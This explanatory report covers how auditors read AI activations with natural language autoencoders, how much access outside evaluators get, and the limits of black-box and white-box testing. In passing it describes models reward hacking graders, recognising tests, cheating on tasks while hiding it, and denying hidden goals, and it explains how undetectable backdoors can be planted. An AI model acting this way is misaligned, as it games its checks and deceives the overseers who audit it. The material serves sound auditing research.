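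Three features of the method help keep explanations readable. First, the warm start trains the AV to write coherent summaries. In early experiments without it, some runs produced garbled text even as their FVE increased. Second, the penalty discourages the AV from drifting away from this style, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the quality of the writing still declined during training. Third, explanations must be shorter than 500 tokens, while the activations used in training come from longer texts, so the AV cannot copy out everything, though it sometimes quotes whole sentences. The researchers also found little evidence of a private code in the explanations, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly.

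The explanations can still be false. The penalty keeps the AV close to the style of Claude's summaries, which are specific and confident, even when an activation doesn't support such a claim. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers warm-started an NLA on deliberately implausible summaries. It ended up with almost the same reconstruction score as a normal NLA, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

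Longer training doesn't reliably help either. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations revealed the method behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written. On both tests, the explanations improved for about the first 100 training steps and then got worse, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. They suggest that the AV gradually replaces information an auditor would want with information that improves the reconstruction more.

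It is somewhat surprising, then, that the explanations are informative at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tentatively suggest that, within a few hundred tokens, describing what the model is computing may help the AR more than quoting the text. They expect that enough further training could still produce a private code or more copying.

### Compared with other ways of reading activations

The main tools for reading activations differ in what they need from the auditor and in what they return:

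| Tool | What the auditor has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A property to look for, with labelled examples | A score for that property, usually read as yes or no |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Labels for the features in its dictionary | The few features that are active |
| Activation oracle | A question | An answer in words |
| NLA | Only the activation | A description in words |

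If the auditor knows what to look for, a probe is often better than a description. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B sums such as "4 * 7 =" and had the AV's counterpart describe the activation just before the answer. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the correct answer was. A linear probe on activations from the same position identified the first digit of the answer every time on problems of medium difficulty, so the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. But somebody had to decide to look for a digit, and an auditor facing unexplained behaviour may not know what to look for.

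An SAE doesn't need a question, but its dictionary is fixed after training and has gaps that are hard to predict. If it has the features, it can output "Russian" and "user", whereas an NLA can output a full statement, such as that the user writes in English but is a Russian speaker. An SAE's labels can also mislead. Researchers check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active, but Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this check if it describes something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature represents.

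SAEs and probes have the advantage of being simpler. They apply a few fixed operations to an activation, so they have little capacity to add information that isn't in it. An AV is a complete language model, and nobody can trace a given sentence in its explanation to a given part of the activation. The explanation may include a conclusion that the AV reached itself. For example, if an auditor wants to know what a model has computed halfway through a mathematics problem, an AV that recognises the problem might solve it and give its own answer.

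Activation oracles have this problem as well, and the auditor's question makes it worse. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the NLA's explanations had described the user as Russian long before the answer, though no question had hinted at it. An auditor with an oracle would have had to think to ask whether the user's native language was Russian, and a "yes" would have been weak evidence because the question itself suggests the answer.

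Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. These were simple oracles trained on a single narrow dataset, so better ones may be more reliable. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found similar problems in publicly released oracles. Their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when the researchers asked for details, the oracles gave confident but fabricated ones.

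An auditor can ask an oracle about something that an NLA explanation leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles can recover facts and harmful tendencies that a model acquired in later training, even when nothing in the prompt refers to them. It might make sense to read NLA explanations for ideas and then follow up with an oracle or a probe.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) combines an oracle with something like an SAE. One model reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a second model answers the auditor's question from that list alone. The auditor can see which concepts the answer was based on, but any information the list leaves out is lost.

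### The choice of layer

An NLA reads activations from a single layer, which its developers must choose before training. Anthropic's main NLAs for Claude read a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The published NLAs read layer 41 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, which are at a similar depth.

A late layer may lack information that earlier layers computed. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, but what it adds can cancel what is already there. One example is the model that Anthropic trained to believe that automated graders reward chocolate in recipes, and to add chocolate for that reason. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned such graders. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through never did, although they often mentioned individual habits like the chocolate. An auditor using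 only the later layer would therefore have missed the reason for these habits.

The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had located a relevant feature there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have this information, so if a theme is missing from an NLA's explanations, that is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

Bazzani and Mossing found the same effect with models trained to keep a secret word. They trained their NLA only on layer 24 of the model's 36, but for six of the words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", it revealed the secret more reliably from an earlier layer's activations. They also inserted concepts at layer 12, and the NLA detected these better at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24. They have since built a version that takes in 28 layers at once, which makes the choice of layer less important.

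## What access each method needs, and who has it

A developer can let outsiders see only a model's answers, give them the weights, or choose an arrangement somewhere in between. Each arrangement allows some audit methods and rules out others:

| Access | What the auditor receives | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, plus written reasoning if the developer shows it | Prompt lists, automated investigators such as Petri, experiments that change the prompt |
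| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for possible next tokens | Measuring how close the model came to a different answer |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | A retrained model to question, without its weights | Trying to bring out behaviour that prompts alone do not |
| Activations read remotely | Vectors for chosen texts, computed on someone else's machines | Training and using linear probes and SAEs |
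| Full weights | A copy of the model to run, inspect and change | All of these, plus training an NLA or an activation oracle |

Text-only access may or may not include the model's raw chain of thought. Developers often show ordinary customers only a summary of it, or none of it, and reserve the raw version for chosen testers.

Token probabilities can greatly reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only text needs about 10,000 tries, on average, to see one such answer, but a tester with token probabilities can read off 0.01% after a single try. This works best when the behaviour depends on one word. It works less well for a paragraph of bad advice, which can be phrased in many ways, or for a reasoning model, whose answer also depends on the reasoning it writes first, which can vary between tries.

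With a fine-tuning interface, the auditor uploads example conversations, the developer's software adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates them, and the auditor questions the fine-tuned model. If a few dozen examples bring out an ability that the model had not shown before, the model probably had it already, but after thousands of examples, the training may have taught it.

### Why an NLA needs the weights

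Training a linear probe requires only activations and labels, and training an SAE requires only activations, so an auditor could train either from a remote feed of activations. Training an NLA also requires the target model's weights, because the activation verbalizer (AV) and the activation reconstructor (AR) both start as copies of the target.

Starting from a copy helps because, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, models already have some ability to describe their own activations, and the warm start builds on it. The AR also benefits, since its layers already compute vectors of the kind it has to produce. An unrelated model would represent the same ideas with different combinations of numbers, often in vectors of a different length. Someone could try to train a translation between the two models' vectors, but the published NLAs do not do this.

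A copy of the target also retains what the target learned in training. To audit the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds chocolate to recipes, the researchers started the NLA from that same model. The NLA's explanations sometimes named an invented Oxford study of graders' biases. The target had been trained on texts about this study but the NLA had not, so the name must have come from the copied weights. An NLA built from another model could not have produced it. But an AV started from such a copy might mention the study even when the activation contains no trace of it, and an auditor cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

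Once an NLA exists, reading a new transcript takes only the transcript's activations and the AV. This helps less with a closed model, because the AV is a retrained copy of the model, and sharing it with an outsider would give away most of what the developer protects by keeping the weights secret. In practice, the AV has to stay on machines that the developer trusts.

A developer may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully. They typically start the NLAs for Claude from early snapshots in a model's later training, and these also appear to work on the model before that training and on other branches of it. If this holds generally, a developer can reuse one NLA throughout a model's development, and an outsider can apply a published Gemma NLA to a modified Gemma.

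However, someone auditing a new version mainly wants to know what has changed, and an AV trained on the old version may describe a new kind of activation in terms it learned from the old one. To audit the chocolate model, the researchers trained a new NLA from that model, and they say they would do the same for a production model.

### What training and reading cost

For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the joint training of the AV and the AR took 1.5 days on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips:

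$$36 \text{ hours} \times 16 \text{ GPUs} = 576 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, this comes to about $1,700, which a university group could afford. The figure excludes the warm start, the summaries that Claude writes for it, and any failed runs. Since an NLA reads only one layer, an auditor who doesn't know which layer matters may have to train several. Raising the reconstruction score (FVE) quickly gets expensive, because each gain of the same size requires doubling the number of training steps.

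If the GPU time needed grew in proportion to model size, an NLA for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,500 GPU-hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the procedure may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. But Anthropic has trained NLAs for Claude Opus 4.6 and used them in an audit, so a large developer can afford them.

Reading is the more persistent cost. The AV writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and because it is as large as the target, each of those tokens takes about as much computation as a token of the target's own output. Explaining every token of an answer therefore costs roughly 500 times as much as writing the answer did. The prices below assume $10 per million generated tokens:

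| What the auditor reads | Tokens the AV writes | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 positions in one transcript | 25,000 | $0.25 |
| All positions in a 10,000-token transcript | 5 million | $50 |
| 50 positions in each of 1,000 transcripts | 25 million | $250 |
| All positions in 1,000 such transcripts | 5 billion | $50,000 |

Karvonen and colleagues' AI agent completed a black-box investigation of one behaviour for $1–2. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every position with an NLA once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens, and transcripts in production audits are often longer. They also rule out applying an NLA to every token a model produces during reinforcement learning. Probes and SAEs are much simpler and might be practical for this.

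Auditors therefore sample, and a sample can miss things. If a fraction $f$ of the positions would reveal what the auditor is looking for, the probability that 50 random positions all miss it is

$$(1-f)^{50}$$

If a revealing passage takes up 100 tokens of a 5,000-token response, $f$ is 2% and the sample misses the passage 36% of the time. It would miss a 10-token passage 90% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem in the blackmail scenario. When they sampled 50 random positions per response, the NLA detected less evaluation awareness than the model's own written remarks revealed. Those remarks took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. Sampling was only part of the cause, because even the explanations for tokens right beside a remark did not mention a test. In this scenario, an auditor would have learned more from reading the text, using a tiny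 fraction of the compute.

Knowing which activations to read helps an auditor. In the chocolate model, explanations mentioned graders' biases most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In a typical successful audit, an AI agent first got the model to show one of its odd habits and then applied the NLA to that response. Behavioural testing supplied the transcript, so the agent had to read only a small number of activations.

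### What open weights make possible

An outsider with the hardware can do all of this on an open model without anyone's permission. Anthropic's team released its training code along with NLAs for several open models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The team and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, built a page where visitors can generate explanations without their own hardware.

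Running the larger NLAs privately requires several high-end GPUs. The Llama-3.3-70B target model, its AV and its AR have about 188 billion parameters in total. At the usual two bytes per parameter, they take up 376 gigabytes, which requires five H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Someone who only wants to read explanations can leave out the AR and use four. Training takes several times more memory because the software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts.

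Remote services can provide some of this access. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by researchers at Northeastern University with US National Science Foundation funding, hosts large open models for other scientists. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs it on its own computers and returns the results. This is enough to train a probe or to steer a model, which means adding a vector to its activations to change what it does. Training an NLA is a much bigger job because it involves adjusting two more models, each about the size of the target, for days.

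The released NLAs are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger open models now exist, but few outsiders can afford to run the largest.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Adding an NLA with an AR two thirds as deep as the target would bring the total to roughly 2.7 trillion. Even at one byte per parameter, just holding Kimi K2 and the NLA's two models in memory would take 34 H100s.

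Studying an open model can't show whether a closed model of similar ability, such as Claude, recognised a test without saying so in a particular transcript, because developers train their models on different data and reward different behaviour. It can show that models of that strength are able to do so.

### What outside auditors of closed models get

The developer of a closed model decides what access an outside evaluator gets. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface in June, before its release. OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without the usual safeguards. The list of what OpenAI provided included neither weights nor activations. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their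 most capable internal models, also with raw chains of thought.

METR thinks this kind of access will become less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. METR argues that evaluators cannot settle that question with traditional pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

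Some evaluators get access to a company's internal systems, including the monitors that watch AI agents. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, to distinguish it from white-box access to the model itself. An evaluator can have extensive outside-the-box access and still be unable to read the model's activations. For example, METR staff have spent three weeks at a time looking for weaknesses in the agent monitoring at Anthropic and at OpenAI.

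Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model from outside is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Access to activations would help mainly with the third problem. For the first two, evaluators need earlier versions of the model and a view of how the company operates.

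In September 2026, several AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the commitment but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence the companies' decisions.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model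 architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

The terms in that report don't mention weights or activations. The internal tools may well include an NLA, since Anthropic's own auditors have used NLAs, but the phrase "roughly on a par" with risk staff is too vague to confirm this.

Two other METR projects at Anthropic show how access to evidence differs from permission to publish it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, the company's August risk report, and had no access to the model's internals. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything in the review, but it redacted nothing.

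METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know roughly what METR relied on, but they cannot check most of it.

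Redaction was less of an obstacle in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had access to a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish that partial disagreement and describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

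**OpenAI.** In November the company named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its description of what they may receive "based on what each evaluation needs". The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some stage of training, but access to one can mean anything from a download to permission to send it prompts. The arrangements for each assessor are more specific:

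| Assessor | What it gets | Weights or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, and tools and computing power for its own tests | Not specified |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software | Activations, since the task is to analyse model internals |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, transcripts and monitoring records | Only sampling mentioned |
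| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Neither mentioned |

Goodfire has the clearest access to a model's internals. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement could make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check than an audit would.

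Apollo's terms put more emphasis on publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI and is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

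The nonprofit research lab Transluce describes its access terms in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviours such as deception. They can use some of their own tools and ask for more access as they go. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

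Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the assessors are well chosen and the work is worth having, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow it.

**The European Union.** These agreements all depend on a developer's consent, but the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without it. Under Article 92, the Commission may do this if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or if it is investigating large-scale risks. It may appoint independent experts to help. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide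 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The article lets the Commission request access through interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code. It doesn't mention weights or activations, though the wording seems broad enough to cover both. The safety and security chapter of the accompanying Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, lists activations among the kinds of access that evaluation teams should have where appropriate. The developer first judges what is appropriate, so a signatory could comply without letting an outside evaluator read activations.

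### Why developers set limits, and how auditors could work within them

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A thief could run the model without paying for its training, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Even much narrower access can leak part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used information about token probabilities to recover the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, for less than $20 each. They could not recover the rest of the weights this way, but their result helps explain why developers are careful about sharing even numbers that seem harmless.

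Every outside auditor is also another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a successful attack could have been far more serious if METR had stored a closed model's weights on its servers.

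Confidentiality is a separate concern. Anthropic says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR accepts that developers may reasonably check reports for such details, because they might otherwise share less. METR understood informally that OpenAI would review its post on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

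One remedy is to have the auditor work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, and Transluce's staff will work on devices that OpenAI supplies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that this arrangement allows deeper access under stronger security controls than sending material to outsiders. GovAI also recommends that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A secure site protects the weights well but does little about confidentiality, because the auditor still has to take some evidence out to publish it.

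The auditor could also submit a mediated query, which the developer runs on the auditor's behalf. For an NLA, the auditor would choose the transcripts and positions, and the developer would compute the activations, run the AV on its own machines, and return only the explanations. The developer would keep the weights, and could screen a few hundred words of English for trade secrets more easily than a vector of several thousand numbers.

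The auditor would then have to trust the developer to run the right model and return every explanation unedited. The auditor could partly check this by including transcripts whose subject is obvious, sending the same request more than once under different labels, or having a trusted third party watch the computation. The developer would still choose the training method and the layer. An auditor of the chocolate model who could query only the later-layer NLA could not have found out what that NLA missed.

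## What outputs alone and weights alone can show in principle

An ordinary language model, A, and a second model, B, could be identical except for one extra unit in an MLP in one of B's middle layers. The unit outputs zero unless the prompt contains a particular ten-letter password, in which case it adds a vector to the residual stream that switches off B's safeguards.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
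|---|---|---|
| A question about Texas | Answers | Gives the same answer |
| A request for malware | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same request with a wrong password | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same request with the right password | Refuses | Complies |

There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, so a tester who tries a million of them has a 1 in 141 million chance of finding the password. On prompts without the password, the two models behave identically, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart.

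Reading activations doesn't help either. Without the password the extra unit adds nothing, so every activation in B's residual stream equals the corresponding one in A's, and an NLA would describe them the same way. But someone who compared the two sets of weights would notice the extra unit.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the limits of behavioural testing as a problem of identifiability, because a finite set of tests can't distinguish between models that would all pass it, and some of those models may behave badly elsewhere. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt said it was an evaluation but diverged when the prompt only implied it. Tests can still find failures and measure compliance on the kinds of prompts they cover.

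Hidden behaviours in real models are often easier to find than B's. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) reports that the model denied having a hidden goal under repeated questioning and admitted it only when given a password. A tester who counted words in the model's physics answers could have found the habit without the password, although FAR.AI uses the model to argue that outputs may contain no evidence of a secret goal.

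### How wrong a tester can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a rare trigger can mislead a tester. Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test prompts but at least a fraction $\delta$ of real ones, and raises the average harm per answer by $L$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester draws $m$ random test prompts and estimates the harm in real use. Whatever method the tester uses, its average error for either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

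$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 test prompts and half of real prompts, with $L = 1$ and 1,000 tests, this comes to 11 percentage points. If a trigger appears in one in 1,000 test prompts, the tester needs 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of including it, consistent with the 3/$n$ rule.

Srivastava shows that choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers doesn't help a tester find triggers scattered at random, because every new prompt has the same chance of containing one. But these triggers are also just as rare in real use, on average, so the guaranteed error in the example falls to about 0.002 percentage points. Cryptography makes it possible for a trigger to be common in use and still impossible for such a tester to find, but only if somebody outside the test knows a secret.

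### A backdoor that queries cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor wants to sell approvals secretly, and could do so with a digital signature, the technique software companies use to prove that an update is theirs:

1. The contractor generates a secret key, which can sign messages, and a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.
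2. The contractor adds a routine to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise the decision stands.
4. For a paying customer, the contractor signs the application with the secret key and hides the signature in those digits.

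The bank can submit as many applications as it likes, but to find even one on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, it would have to forge a signature. That is infeasible with realistic computing power if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any classifier. Seeing some of the contractor's doctored applications would not help the bank make new ones.

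If the bank inspected the classifier's code, it could notice the signature-checking routine, which this construction does not hide. The bank still could not produce an application that triggers the routine. White-box access could therefore reveal that something was wrong, which no feasible number of queries could do.

### When the weights do not help either

The same work describes another backdoor that full inspection does not reveal, in a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by a list of random numbers and passes the result through a cosine. Training adjusts only how the network combines the units' outputs. The contractor uses the agreed data and training procedure but tampers with the random numbers, so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every unit's output and reverses the network's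 decision.

The bank can examine every weight and the training data, but it cannot efficiently distinguish the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of one-hidden-layer network, under a different hardness assumption.

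Anyone who sees one input before and after it is changed to trigger this backdoor can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, then use it on other inputs. It is not known whether the backdoor can be made to survive further training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the backdoor provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

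Bogdanov and colleagues extend the result to some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer can then take any input and construct a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. In a proof of concept, a network gave nearly identical outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it.

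The honest and backdoored networks here are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart. With that power, the auditor could find a pair of inputs that the network fails to distinguish, but honestly trained networks of this type have such pairs too, so finding one would not show that the network is backdoored.

None of these networks resembles Claude or GPT, whose first layers are trained rather than fixed at random. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to language models, but only if developers also scramble their honest models with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. The theorems also concern a trainer who hides something deliberately, so they do not establish how hard it is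 to find accidental flaws, which are what auditors of commercial models mostly look for.

These results show that white-box access is not a guarantee. A bank worried about the random-number attack would do better to supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the contractor used them. The bank would then be checking how the model was trained as well as the finished model.

### The case for white-box access, premise by premise

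Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient begins with five weaknesses of black-box tests:

| Premise | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| A finite number of queries cannot rule out failures. | True, as model B shows. Weights solve this only for someone who understands the computation thoroughly, and Casper and colleagues call that an open challenge for large models. |
| The choice of queries biases the results, and developers can train a model to pass known tests. | True, though auditors can reduce the problem with secret tests or recent real conversations. |
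| An auditor cannot test components separately, for example to learn whether the model or a filter blocked a request. | True, but users also encounter the whole system, so its combined behaviour matters more to them. |
| Explanations of a decision based only on inputs and outputs often mislead. | True of models' accounts of themselves, but less so of controlled changes to the prompt. |
| Finding a failure gives little idea of how to fix it. | Largely true, but this matters more to the developer than to an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release. |

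With a model's weights, an auditor can compute, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. This works very well for image classifiers. The advantage is smaller for language models because text changes in whole tokens, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks are competitive. An auditor without a model's weights can sometimes use another model's. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from strings that researchers had computed on open models and then tried on the closed ones.

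White-box auditors can also alter activations directly and see whether the model misbehaves. This can expose a backdoor whose trigger nobody would guess. In model B, an auditor could add various vectors to the residual stream and might find one that switches off the safeguards. But some altered activations may not correspond to any possible prompt, so a failure found this way may never occur in use. The method is more useful when the model does not misbehave, because withstanding a wider range of disturbances than prompts can cause is stronger evidence of safety.

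Srivastava's formal results support white-box access less than they appear to, because the white-box auditor's advantage comes from having real-world data, not from access to the weights. The white-box theorem gives the number of samples an auditor needs to estimate real-world harm using a probe that detects the trigger inside the model. For a probe that is 90% accurate on both triggered and ordinary inputs, the formula gives about 62,000 samples for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The theorem assumes that such a probe exists and that its accuracy is known. It also gives the white-box auditor samples from real use, which the black-box auditor in the other theorems does not have. With those samples, a black-box auditor could grade the answers directly and, by the same statistical inequality, would need only about 740.

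Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the value of access more directly. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see.

One audit estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the error of the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is the difference between two average outputs.

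In another audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the auditor rates a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one. Access to the classifier's raw score and hidden layers raised the auditor's AUROC by about 0.19 in total.

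The remaining audit tested lie detectors on four open language models. Activations from the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and earlier layers added almost nothing. Detectors trained on 100 transcripts with the output layer's activations averaged 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without them. This supports Casper and colleagues, but only for lies like those in the training data. On new kinds of lies, the average AUROC with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 across models. It fell to chance for one kind, in which a model gives a different answer under pressure. For those lies, detectors that also used activations did slightly worse than detectors that used token probabilities alone. The detectors had probably learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

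White-box access is therefore most valuable when an auditor asks a question that outputs cannot settle, such as whether a statement is a lie, and when the auditor's tool works on cases unlike those used to build it. Recent policy proposals match the level of access to the stakes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that white-box access might suit models whose capabilities have increased sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that deeper access will become increasingly important as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis.

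### What the weights leave out

Chatbot users almost never interact with the bare model. The provider adds a system prompt, filters the question or the answer, gives the model tools, and may route easy questions to a cheaper model. It may also compress the weights by storing each number with fewer bits (quantization).

A deployed service's filters and system prompt can make an audit of the weights alone misleading. The audited model may give dangerous instructions that a filter would block, or refuse requests that the service grants because someone added a harmful system prompt. An auditor could not discover the filter or the system prompt from the weights. A query to the service tests all the components together, which supports the view in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice. However, the result applies only to the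 interface tested and the date of the test, because a provider can change any component without notice.

### Checking which model an interface serves

An auditor who has examined a model can compare outputs to check whether a public interface serves the same model. Because single answers vary by chance, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a sample from the interface.

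Suppose the trusted copy completes a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the interface gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same word. The trusted answers match each other in two positions, and so do the interface's. Across the two sources, the average is only 0.5. The test statistic adds the two within-source averages and subtracts twice the average between sources:

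$$2 + 2 - 2 \times 0.5 = 3$$

A large value suggests that the sources differ. To judge whether 3 is large, the auditor recalculates the value for every other way of splitting the four answers into pairs. The other two groupings give 0 and −3, so the real grouping has the highest value, but that would happen by luck one time in three. With hundreds of answers, luck is a much less plausible explanation.

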